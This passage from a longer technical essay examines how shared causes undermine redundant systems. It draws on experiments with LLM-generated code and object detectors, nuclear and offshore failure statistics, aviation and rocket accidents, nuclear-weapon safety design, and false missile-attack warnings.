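Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (July 2026) covered far more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the remaining programs on about 30 tests per problem, roughly two thirds of them edge cases such as inputs of the maximum size.

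They measured how much of the possible benefit voting delivers:

share realised = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) ÷ (reliability with voting if independent − average reliability of one program)

Reliability here means the chance of passing every test for a problem. Three versions achieved 0.43 of the possible gain in reliability, and five achieved 0.44. When all the versions came from the same model, these shares fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Writing the versions in different programming languages helped a little, and rewording the request made hardly any difference. The best pairing of models achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five, so choosing models for their different weaknesses improves reliability.

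Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The 0.88 is hard to interpret because the paper's counts imply that only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test. No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model, which reached 0.98 alone and 0.97 in its most reliable pairing.

The calculation of the result expected under independence assumes that all tests for a problem are equally hard, so part of the shortfall reflects differences in difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee attribute joint failures to these differences, and a user loses the benefit of voting either way. The overlap was stronger when the comparison included only edge cases.

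Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most failed because they relied on the overall dimensions of a grid and ignored how the values were arranged on it. Different failure patterns can therefore make programs seem more diverse than they are.

They argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because the specifications are unambiguous. This is plausible for errors caused by misread requirements, but a short problem may also allow fewer different solutions than a large system does. Their twelve models did not include the largest available, and the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models.

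### Several object detectors

The same idea applies to programs that are learned from data rather than written by hand. Vehicles with learned perception depend on object detectors, which are models trained on labelled images to find things such as cars and pedestrians in a picture. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (October 2026) tested groups of detectors on 2,000 scenes from a driving simulator, running either up to five different detectors on the same picture or one detector on pictures from up to five cameras.

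A single detector handled 81% of objects correctly, counting each false detection as an object it got wrong. With five different detectors, at least one was right on 96% of objects, and all five were right on 63%. With five cameras, the figures were 90% and 69%. In each case, the result of any vote must lie between the two figures.

Errors overlapped here too. Two detectors from successive generations of the YOLO design were both wrong on 15.6% of objects. Given their combined error rates, that figure would have been at most about 4.1% if their errors were independent. The pair with the least overlap, built on different designs, were both wrong on 7.1%, compared with at most 3.9% under independence. Using different designs helped, as Littlewood and Miller's model suggests it might, but even the best pair were wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

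A wider range between the limits does not guarantee a better vote. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the best single detector reached 0.588. Accepting anything reported by at least half the detectors gave 0.609 with four detectors and 0.559 with five. The central camera alone scored 0.522, but five cameras together scored 0.374 because those further to the side had a poorer view of the objects that counted. All these figures come from one simulated town, and Nagao and Machida have not yet tried their method on real images.

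### From laboratory programs to certified systems

These experiments can detect dependence and measure the average benefit of voting because the experimenters have a reference answer for every input and can try thousands of combinations. They cannot provide a failure rate for an aircraft or a reactor. Even for the 27 agent programs and the 11,844 groups that never failed, a million tests show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most about three in a million. Certified systems need much lower rates, and Butler and Finelli showed that at such rates testing cannot establish independence either.

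Certified software also goes through far more testing than 200 cases, and it is unclear how this changes the overlap. Knight and Leveson suggested that shared faults may be the most likely to survive testing, because the people who write tests find the same things difficult as the programmers do. A later experiment by Shimeall and Leveson, with eight programs, supports this, since extensive testing was not likely to find the faults that caused joint failures. If this holds in general, better testing makes each version fail less often, but a larger fraction of the remaining failures are shared.

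An average is also a poor guide to the particular versions that a designer installs. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, point out that the earlier models describe a randomly chosen pair, and they set out to predict the reliability of a specific one. Pairs differed widely in the 1986 data. Programs 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected if their failures were independent. Program 7, written in Virginia, failed only 71 times in the million tests, and program 12, written in California, failed on all 71 of those inputs.

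## Operating records and accident investigations

In a working plant, there is no reference answer to check each result against, and analysts have to decide afterwards whether two failures had the same cause. They have done this on a large scale for US nuclear plants and Norwegian offshore installations.

### Shared failures in nuclear plants

Idaho National Laboratory collects failure reports from US nuclear plants for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and enters the shared failures in a database that goes back to 1980. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) lists four conditions for an entry. At least two components in the same system of the same plant must fail or degrade. They must do so close enough in time to put the system's task in doubt. They must share a single cause to which similar components were also exposed. The cause must not be the failure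 of equipment outside the components. This last condition excludes some events that an operator would call common-cause failures, such as several valves losing the same hydraulic supply.

The laboratory reports what fraction of failure events disable one, two or more components of a group. For a pair, about 2% of events disable both components, averaged over all types of equipment. The beta factor counts failed components instead of events. Out of 1,000 failure events, about 20 disable both components, which makes 40 of the 1,020 component failures and a beta factor of about 4%. The table applies the same conversion to some of the figures for 2006 to 2020.

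| Equipment and failure | Events that disable both units of a pair | Equivalent beta factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-water intake screens clogged by extreme conditions | 15% | 27% |
| Service-water strainers clogged, all causes | 7.0% | 13% |
| Air-operated valves in backup feedwater, fail to open | 4.8% | 9% |
| Electric pumps in backup feedwater, fail to start | 3.7% | 7% |
| All electric pumps, fail to start | 1.1% | 2% |

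Most of these values fall within the 1% to 10% that the IEC 61508 checklist allows for sensors and valves, and the 5% used for the chemical plant's channels looks reasonable by comparison. The values for the screens and strainers are well outside that range because debris in the intake water reaches all of them at once, however carefully each one is made.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that failures from environmental causes are two to three times as likely as the average failure to affect other components too. Failures that start inside a component, such as wear, are about half as likely as average to do so. An engineer should therefore check a pump's twin quickly if the first pump failed from heat or contaminated water, but the check is less urgent if the cause was a worn bearing.

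Few shared failures disable a whole group, although the simple beta-factor model treats them all as if they did. Only 69 of the 405 events between 1997 and 2020 were complete, meaning that every component in the group failed outright, at the same time and clearly from the same cause.

### Fewer events, weaker estimates

The number of shared failures fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. Complete shared failures fell from 25 in the first period to two in the last. The average fraction of events that disable both units of a pair fell from 4% in the 1991–2005 data to 2% in the 1997–2015 data. Because this fraction fell, shared failures must have declined faster than single ones, which suggests that the plants' defences against shared failures improved.

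The fewer failures a record contains, the less precisely it can be used to estimate the failure rate. With two complete events in four years, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate spans a factor of about thirty. In fifteen years of data on electric pumps failing to start, the laboratory had only four shared events, compared with about 340 single failures. To get usable numbers, the laboratory starts with a general estimate for all equipment, which carries about as much weight as 23 observed failures, and adjusts it with the data for each component.

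Sometimes there are almost no data for adjusting the general estimate. The original 2020 estimates for steam-driven pumps in backup feedwater systems drew on 60 single failures to start and no shared ones. Ma and Kvarfordt then noticed that most of the plants had only one such pump, so a shared failure was impossible there. Only five reactors had two or more, and those five had recorded no failures to start. The corrected figure was therefore the general estimate, which was more than three and a half times the original one, even though no more pumps had failed.

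Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become even harder and say it may need a new method. The records are also weakest on software. In 2024, the NRC asked the laboratory to explore whether operating experience could provide common-cause failure figures for digital control systems. The study was still unfinished in July 2026.

### Shared failures offshore

For the petroleum study cited earlier for its beta factors of 11% to 20%, Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notices from six installations with the people who ran them. Shutdown valves had 279 dangerous failures that self-tests had missed, and 68 of these occurred in 12 events that each affected more than one valve. In the largest event, 19 valves closed too slowly because of badly designed hydraulic connections. In another, 11 valves were of a type that opens on failure, although the application needed valves that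 close. Six fire dampers on one air inlet failed a test together, and the same six failed again two years later without anyone looking further into the cause.

Staff had not recorded many of these as shared failures, even when several alarms or successive tests showed the same fault. An analyst using the raw maintenance log would therefore have counted too many independent failures and calculated too low a beta factor.

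For shutdown valves, Hauge and colleagues suggest a beta factor of 12% instead of the 5% in the earlier handbook. In the running example, this raises the PFD of the two-channel shutdown system from 0.00053 to 0.0011 and lowers the system from level 3 to level 2. The 12% is an average, and the beta factor for these valves ranged from 5% on one installation to 40% on another. At 40%, the pair's PFD would be 0.0035. On one installation, every dangerous fire-damper failure was shared.

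Estimating the beta factor still requires judgement after the failures have been classified. Level sensors had 54 dangerous failures, 13 of them in three shared events that disabled nine, two and two sensors. The two ways of counting described earlier give a beta factor of 24% or 13%, and a third formula gives 18%. The third formula also needs the size of each redundant group, which the records did not contain, so Hauge and colleagues assumed nine, the number of sensors disabled in the largest event.

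SINTEF's later handbook, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), has much more data on failure rates, drawn from 54 facilities and more than three billion operating hours for equipment above the waterline. The rate of hidden dangerous failures for level sensors more than doubled from the 2013 edition. Ottermo et al. attribute the increase mainly to more data and to the difficulty of measuring levels in complex applications. But their beta factors are still based on the 2015 field study. For level sensors they use 10%, between the 6% assumed in 2013 and the 15% the field study suggested.

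These figures don't show that offshore equipment is three times as prone to shared failures as nuclear equipment, because the two sources count failures differently. The offshore reviewers counted components that failed from the same cause even if they served different safety functions, whereas the nuclear database includes them only if they belong to the same system. The nuclear analysts also give less weight to components that had only degraded. Both records show that the right value depends heavily on the equipment and the site, so a designer who copies one number from a handbook may use a value several times too high or too low.

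### Airliner flight controls

Confirming with 95% confidence that a single catastrophic failure condition meets the FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight hour would take three billion flight hours without that failure occurring. All the world's jet airliners together fly well under 100 million hours a year, so this would take more than thirty years even if they were all of one type and the design never changed.

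The Airbus A330 and A340, which pilots fly through computers, are a typical example of how much an operating record can show. The two types had flown over 28 million hours when the Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated the Qantas accident described below, and no airline had lost one because the flight-control computers gave a wrong command. With 95% confidence, the rate of such losses is therefore no more than about one in nine million flight hours. That limit is close to the old British ceiling of one in ten million for all system causes together, but about a hundred times higher than the target for a single failure condition.

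Counting only lost aircraft also ignores close calls. In November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of the three sensors that measure the angle between its wing and the oncoming air froze at similar positions. The computers accepted the two readings that agreed and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew recovered it. That flight would count as a success in a table of fatal accidents, although the voting failed in the way that the common-cause models predict.

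### Byzantine faults in real systems

Byzantine faults, in which one broken unit sends different information to different receivers, have been observed in real systems. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) uses examples of these failures to correct misconceptions about Byzantine faults, including some engineers' view that they are only a theoretical problem.

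Kevin Driscoll has also described a later case involving the Space Shuttle. In May 2008, while technicians were loading propellant for a mission, one of the Shuttle's four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the rest, and during troubleshooting the remaining two disagreed with each other. The cause was a cracked diode in a unit that passed data to the computers, which degraded the signal just enough that they read it differently. All four computers and the cables between them were working properly, so a vote among the computers would have treated working ones as faulty.

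Nobody knows how often such faults occur. They may well be under-recorded, because a technician who removes the outvoted computer and tests it on a bench will find nothing wrong. Without a known rate, the cautious course is to make no limiting assumptions about how a failed component behaves or whether failures coincide, and the NASA guide by Hodson and colleagues requires this of designers unless the agency agrees otherwise.

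### Ariane 501

Accident investigations provide details that incident counts leave out. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, carried two identical units for measuring its attitude and motion, one active and one on standby. Both shut down about 37 seconds after main-engine ignition, and the rocket broke up moments later with four scientific satellites on board.

The inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software carried over from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number no longer fit. The programmers had protected four of seven such conversions and left three unprotected to save processor time. On Ariane 5, the calculation served no purpose after lift-off.

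The active unit had an identical standby in case it failed. The specification required a unit to shut down when it met an error of this sort, which makes sense if the cause is a random hardware fault and the standby is working. But the standby ran the same program on the same data and had shut down 0.07 seconds earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits in response.

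Ariane 4's flight record did not reveal the problem because its flights never produced a number that large. The board also found that nobody had tested the unit on a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory. The case for reusing the unit was a "proven in use" argument, but the operational profile had changed.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising off Western Australia twice pitched down without any command from the crew. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, many of them by hitting the ceiling.

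The aircraft had three units measuring the wing's angle to the air, and its computers had a filter for bad readings. The computers normally used the average of two units. If either differed too much from the middle value of the three, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the live readings. They stopped using any unit that stayed wrong for a full second. The filter could handle a steady error or a single brief spike, but on this flight one unit produced many spikes, some of them 1.2 seconds apart, so a new spike arrived just as the hold expired. The computers accepted an angle of about 50 degrees and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

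The investigators found that this type of unit had produced such spikes on only three occasions in over 128 million hours of operation, and that the aircraft pitched down on only one of them. They never established what triggered the spikes. Airbus was still able to change the filter, because the new version no longer depends on the timing of the spikes.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice within five months, killing 189 people on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and 157 on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing's angle to the air became too steep. Two sensors measured that angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensor MCAS was using read about 21 degrees too high after a faulty calibration. MCAS pushed the nose down more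 than twenty times, doing so again after each correction by the pilots.

The FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures was already in force, but Boeing had rated unintended MCAS action in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. Under that rating, the function did not need a second sensor, so protection depended on the crew. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests of the assumption had left out the other alarms that a false sensor reading sets off, which made the tests easier than the emergencies the crews faced.

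The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This is two-out-of-two voting, which suits a function that the aircraft can safely do without.

The two crashes also show that operating records can quickly refute a very low failure rate, though they can rarely confirm one. The MAX fleet had flown fewer than three million hours by the second crash. If the true rate had been one in a billion per hour, the chance of two such crashes in that time would have been less than one in 200,000. After the first crash, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that there would be about 15 crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but the aircraft kept flying until the second crash.

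### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that about 6,000 A320-family aircraft needed attention. The European regulator ordered airlines to act before the next passenger flight. It warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

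The suspected part was a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons. Each aircraft has two of these computers, and each computer has two processors that check each other, which is meant to catch a corrupted value before it reaches a control surface. The announcement did not explain how a corrupted value got through. For most aircraft, the remedy was to reinstall the previous version of the software, which took a few hours. This suggests that a systematic fault in the newer version left the computer vulnerable to a random upset that the older version could handle.

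Airbus's assessment was preliminary, and the regulator called the computer's malfunction only a possible contributing factor. Some space-weather researchers doubted the solar explanation because the Sun had been fairly quiet that day, and suggested an ordinary cosmic ray instead. If a cosmic ray was the cause, the risk is always present rather than limited to occasional solar storms.

### What the accidents prove

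In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow described hazardous systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to work out what is happening. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident in which several small failures combine unexpectedly. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

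In Perrow's view, redundancy does not solve the problem, because every extra channel, comparator and alarm adds interactions. One of his examples is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, whose builders added metal plates at the bottom of the vessel as a late safety measure. In 1966 one plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing part of the fuel to melt.

Around the same time, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, were studying organizations that seemed to show the opposite. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a well-run nuclear plant were complex and tightly coupled, yet had far fewer serious accidents than their hazards suggested. The researchers credited constant training, leaders who put safety first, a willingness to let junior people make urgent decisions, and redundancy among people. For example, several members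 of a carrier's crew watch each landing, and more than one of them can call it off.

The four cases partly support Perrow. Qantas 72 fits his description well, because a rare hardware fault combined with an unnoticed gap in a filter. The 737 MAX fits badly, because a powerful function relied on one sensor, and properly applying an existing rule would have caught that flaw. The cases are stronger evidence for his narrower point about safety devices, since in three of them a protective function took a false action. Stall protection pitched the Qantas aircraft down, MCAS was meant to keep pilots away from a stall, and Ariane's units shut themselves off because a fault-handling rule required it.

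None of them shows how often this happens. An investigation begins with a failure, so it provides no count of the flights on which the same filter or backup worked. Investigators found the two harmless episodes of data spikes only because the Qantas accident gave them a reason to look. Hindsight also makes the chain of causes look more obvious than it was to engineers who had hundreds of other possible chains to consider. A single investigation can still establish that a particular protection can fail in a particular way.

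The Berkeley studies have the reverse problem, because the researchers chose organizations for their good records. Some organizations with ordinary habits will also have good records for a while by luck. If a team completes 10,000 dangerous operations without an accident, the usual formula only puts its accident rate below about three in 10,000. It can't show whether training or leadership prevented accidents.

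Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the US nuclear weapons command, which had never had an accidental detonation and so looked like a strong case for the Berkeley view. After studying its records of false warnings and near-accidents, he concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. In a 2004 article he added two ways that human behavior can make redundancy backfire. People who know that others are also checking may check less carefully, and managers may use the extra safety margin to run the system harder.

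Critics object that both theories are hard to disprove. Perrow did not say how often accidents should occur, so a clean record of any length can mean that the accident has not happened yet. If an organization considered highly reliable has a disaster, its defenders can say that it had stopped being highly reliable. Near-accidents do not settle the dispute, because one side credits the defences and the other credits luck. A fair test would first grade many systems for complexity and coupling, then compare their accident rates. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 1999 that Perrow defined these two terms too loosely for anyone to do the grading.

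## Nuclear weapons and warning systems

The American nuclear weapons whose history Sagan studied must always work when the president orders their use and never detonate otherwise. The two possible failures are a dud, which is a missed action, and an accidental explosion, which is a false one. Sandia National Laboratories is responsible for the safety of the complete weapon. Weaver, a Sandia engineer, explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that any device that guards against accidents is also a part that can fail when the president orders the weapon's use.

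Suppose the firing signal has to pass through a switch that closes by mistake in one accident out of 1,000 and fails to close on one genuine order out of 1,000. Three such switches in a row, if they fail independently, would all close by mistake in one accident out of a billion, but at least one would fail to close on about three genuine orders out of 1,000. A draft specification in the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) allowed one dud in 200 from the arming and fuzing system, so the three switches would use up more than half of the allowance. The same draft allowed one detonation in 50,000 without the proper signals, a limit 250 times stricter.

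The military did not always accept safety features that might make weapons less reliable. When Sandia's engineers proposed extra switches for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected on those grounds. Yet planners can compensate for a dud by aiming a second weapon at the same target, while every extra weapon increases the chance of an accidental explosion.

### How many accidental explosions to accept

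A military office at Sandia Base wrote the 1957 report, which is often called a Sandia study. Its officers found only one earlier study that might supply a numerical limit for accidental explosions. In that 1955 study, the Army listed major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years and matched each with a nuclear explosion that would do similar harm. The Army inferred that since the nation had survived those disasters, it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate. For peacetime, the Army proposed about a tenth of that rate. Hellman transcribed the peacetime limits in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. The last column gives the chance of ten years without an explosion in each class.

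| Explosive yield | Accepted accidents per year | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 | 99.95% |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 3 in 10,000 | 99.7% |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 1 in 500 | 98% |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 | 92% |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 1 in 20 | 61% |

Together, these limits would have allowed a 45% chance of at least one accidental nuclear explosion per decade, nearly all of it from the smallest weapons. The officers thought that 61% was too low and tightened the limit for that class. They also doubted that the public would treat such an accident like an earthquake, because people would blame the military. Commanders might also mistake the explosion for an attack.

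Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, found the work sloppy. By his count, about 500 Americans a year die in natural disasters. An explosion of the largest size once every 100,000 years would have to kill 50 million people to match that rate. He overlooked the officers' remark that the peacetime limits were a tenth of the disaster rate, which reduces the implied toll to five million. But fifty years of records are not enough to determine how often the largest disasters occur, so the top rows of the table must be extrapolated.

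To get a limit for a single weapon, the officers multiplied the accepted yearly rate by a ten-year life and divided by the expected number of weapons. They recommended a design goal of a chance of accidental detonation, from all causes, of less than one in 10 million over a weapon's lifetime. If that made a weapon unusable, they would accept one in 50,000 for all but the smallest weapons. This looser limit applied only while the weapons stood ready for use, including aboard aircraft, when they were most likely to be in a crash.

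Existing specifications left out human error. The officers assumed that it would cause about ten times as many accidental detonations as component failures, so they allowed components only a tenth of the total. They admitted that the ratio was an educated guess.

### Goldsboro

In February 1958, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission called the possibility of an accidental nuclear explosion "so remote as to be negligible", according to a newspaper story, *Report On Dangers Of Nuclear Weapon Mishap*. They cited 12 years of transporting weapons without such an explosion. For most of that time, crews had kept the nuclear core separate from the weapon until shortly before intended use, so a crash could not set off a nuclear explosion. By the late 1950s, manufacturers were sealing the core inside. The sealed weapons were easier to maintain and quicker to use, but a safety record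 based mostly on weapons with separate cores was poor evidence of how safe they were.

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up with two hydrogen bombs on board. One bomb's parachute opened, and it landed almost intact. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later reviewed the accident in a memo that became public in 2013. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb. One did not work in the air, and the breakup of the aircraft defeated two more. The fourth, which he called "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", was still set to safe.

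The bomb had less protection than a count of its four mechanisms suggests. Some of them sensed the conditions of a bomb drop, which are much the same whether a crew releases the bomb or it falls out of a broken aircraft. However reliable these devices were, they could not distinguish an ordered release from an accidental one. Only the switch was independent of this common cause, because it depended on whether the crew had armed the bomb.

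Nobody knows how likely that switch was to fail. Jones noted that crews had flown with such switches already enabled because of shorted wires or human error. Sandia's investigation, which the National Security Archive published in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014), found that the crash moved the second bomb's switch to the armed setting. That bomb broke apart on impact. The accident therefore defeated the switch in the second bomb and most of the other protections in the first.

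In 1964, an aircraft carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and burned, exposing the weapons to extreme cold and then extreme heat, a combination their designers had not planned for. Bombers carrying four weapons each crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, and both crashes scattered radioactive material. The Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air the day after the Thule crash.

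### The Walske criteria

Officials were using probabilities that they could not compare. According to Weaver, some agencies assumed that an accident had happened and calculated the chance that it would cause a nuclear explosion. Others multiplied that figure by the chance of the accident. It was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered a year or a weapon's lifetime.

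In March 1968, Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that gave weapon designers the military's requirements, settled these points in a letter. Before a weapon receives the signal that begins arming (for a missile warhead, the acceleration of launch), its components may cause a premature nuclear detonation with a probability of no more than:

- one in a billion per weapon lifetime, in normal conditions
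- one in a million per accident, in abnormal conditions.

Under a related rule, if the weapon's conventional explosive starts to detonate at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield must also be below one in a million.

The letter defines normal conditions as those in which the weapon must remain fully reliable, and abnormal conditions as those in which it need not. In *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, Wolfgang (2012) stresses that the design may therefore turn the weapon into a dud in an accident, when nobody needs it to work any more. In storage and on alert, the requirement that the weapon "always" work when ordered conflicts with the requirement that it "never" detonate otherwise, but only the second requirement applies after a crash.

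The criteria cover component malfunctions before arming begins, but not an unauthorized launch or a properly ordered launch in response to a false warning.

### Designing for accidents that nobody has listed

Sandia set up a safety group at about the same time, and it concluded that the available methods could not show whether a weapon met such figures. Too few weapons had been in accidents to provide useful statistics. Weapons had survived several fires and crashes, but possible accidents varied too much for this to show how they would fare in the next one.

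Testing could not fill the gap either, since confirming a limit of one in a million takes millions of tests. Wolfgang estimates that tens or hundreds of thousands of parts would be needed, but even that is more than the factories would ever make. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, adds that each test destroys the hardware, and that no number of tests would be enough while the range of possible accidents, such as plane crashes, remains uncertain (the operational profile, in the terms used earlier).

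The group also found in experiments that a fire could melt circuit boards, forming new connections, and bring wires from opposite sides of a warhead into contact. Designers had wrongly expected soldered joints to separate in a fire and short circuits to leave the weapon inoperable. A component designed for ordinary service might behave in almost any way in a fire. The engineers filled a room with burned circuit boards to convince their managers and visiting defense officials of this.

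The group therefore looked for designs whose behavior in an accident it could predict from basic physics, without knowing the details of the accident. Within two years it had drafted an approach called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, which rests on three principles.

**Isolation** keeps energy away from the parts that can start a detonation. These parts sit inside a metal barrier, and outside electrical energy can reach them only when a switch, which Sandia calls a strong link, lets it through. The switch must stay in the safe position under severe conditions, even if damage eventually breaks it.

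**Incompatibility** means that the switch responds only to something an accident is very unlikely to produce. A loose wire can start a motor that runs on the aircraft's ordinary electricity, so a strong link instead opens the way only after it receives a long, specific pattern of signals, which the weapon does not store. If the pattern had 20 steps with two equally likely options each, random signals would match it about once in a million tries. Signals in a real accident may repeat or follow a pattern, so designers can't rely on that arithmetic alone. A wrong pattern locks the switch permanently, which protects against accidents but means that an error in a genuine order would produce a dud.

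The pattern is also good evidence that a person intended to arm the weapon, because it is a long and unusual code. The Goldsboro bomb lacked such evidence, since falling can be accidental.

**Inoperability** deals with accidents that no barrier can survive. A long fuel fire will eventually weaken any metal. Designers therefore make a part needed for detonation, called a weak link, from a material that fails at a much lower temperature than the barrier and the strong links. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice cream bar next to a steel lock. The weak link fails first, which leaves the weapon permanently unable to detonate before its protection fails.

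All of this is passive. No sensor has to detect the fire, and no computer has to decide what to do about it.

The military adopted the approach slowly. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes how the Air Force resisted extra safety devices in the 1970s because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons. In 1990, over twenty years after Walske's letter, only about half of the stockpile had the new features.

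### Multiplying one in 1,000 by one in 1,000

Sandia adds a fourth principle, independence, to reach the required numbers. Engineers can't demonstrate that one device fails only once in a million accidents, so they use two separate safety subsystems and aim for each to fail no more than once in 1,000 accidents. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same accident is one in a million. A third subsystem supports a claim of one in a billion for normal conditions.

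The multiplication is very sensitive to shared causes. If only one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both (the best beta factor on Humphreys's checklist), the chance of a double failure is two in a million, twice the limit. With a beta factor of 5%, it is about 50 in a million. For the three subsystems, a shared cause behind one failure in 1,000 would raise the chance of all three failing from one in a billion to one in a million.

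Weaver acknowledges that multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failure modes are independent, which is harder to achieve in more complex designs. He, Wolfgang and Donnell base their case for independence on design features, such as nested barriers and separate locks, rather than on counts of joint failures, for which there have been too few accidents. But the beta factors in nuclear plants and offshore installations also came from channels that engineers had meant to keep separate. Elise Rowan, in a chapter of Ahn, Davydov and colleagues' *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015), warns that some connections between components may appear only under severe damage, when the subsystems are needed most.

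Wolfgang's own examples show where multiplying the probabilities stops working. He describes an imaginary warhead with three switches, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing too early. In a road accident with a fallen power line, he assumes that the crash has destroyed the simplest switch. The chance that the two remaining switches, the strong links, both close too early is then one in a million.

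Wolfgang then adds a fuel fire, which heats both strong links together and, he concedes, reduces their protection to an unknown level. Because the fire is a common cause, multiplying the links' failure probabilities no longer gives a reliable answer. He instead relies on the weak link alone for one-in-a-million protection, a figure that no test could support for a single device, as he explains elsewhere in the paper. His argument really rests on the order of failure, because the condition of the strong links no longer matters if the weak link always fails first.

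This is a better argument than the multiplication, because melting points are well known and vary little between copies of a part. But it holds only if the weak link gets hot enough to fail before the strong links do, even when the fire heats one side of the weapon first, and if no blow breaks the barrier while the weak link is still cold. Donnell tells designers to assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may occur together or in the worst possible order. Yet according to Weaver, weapons typically have a weak link for heat, while weak links for impact or crushing are only encouraged.

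The published reasoning gives good grounds to think that a properly built weapon is much less likely to detonate accidentally than the Goldsboro bomb was. Weaver draws the stronger conclusion that such a weapon meets the Walske criteria in any type of accident, but the figure of one in a million reflects confidence in a design, not a measurement. Donnell admits that some aspects of any design fall short of the "assured safety" that Sandia promises, and Weaver recalls that engineers in the 1950s and 1960s also believed their weapons were safe.

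### False reports of attack

Safeguards against accidental detonation cannot stop a leader from ordering a nuclear strike because of a false warning. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if it is launched from a nearby submarine. A government that wants to launch its own missiles before they are hit therefore has only minutes to check an alarm.

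On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defense command, NORAD, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the operators of the satellites and radars, who had detected no launches, and the officers dismissed the alarm after about six minutes. By then, fighter aircraft had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him.

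On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a changing number of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's screens showed no attack and the sensors had detected nothing, so officers rejected the report within minutes. When the false report recurred three days later, engineers traced it to a faulty chip, worth less than a dollar, in a communications device. The device constantly tested the line by sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with the number of missiles set to zero. The chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

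The Soviet Union had a similar scare in September 1983. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The satellite had probably detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors within about five minutes that it was a false alarm. He later said he did not expect an American attack to begin with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar, which could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon, eventually confirmed his judgment by detecting nothing.

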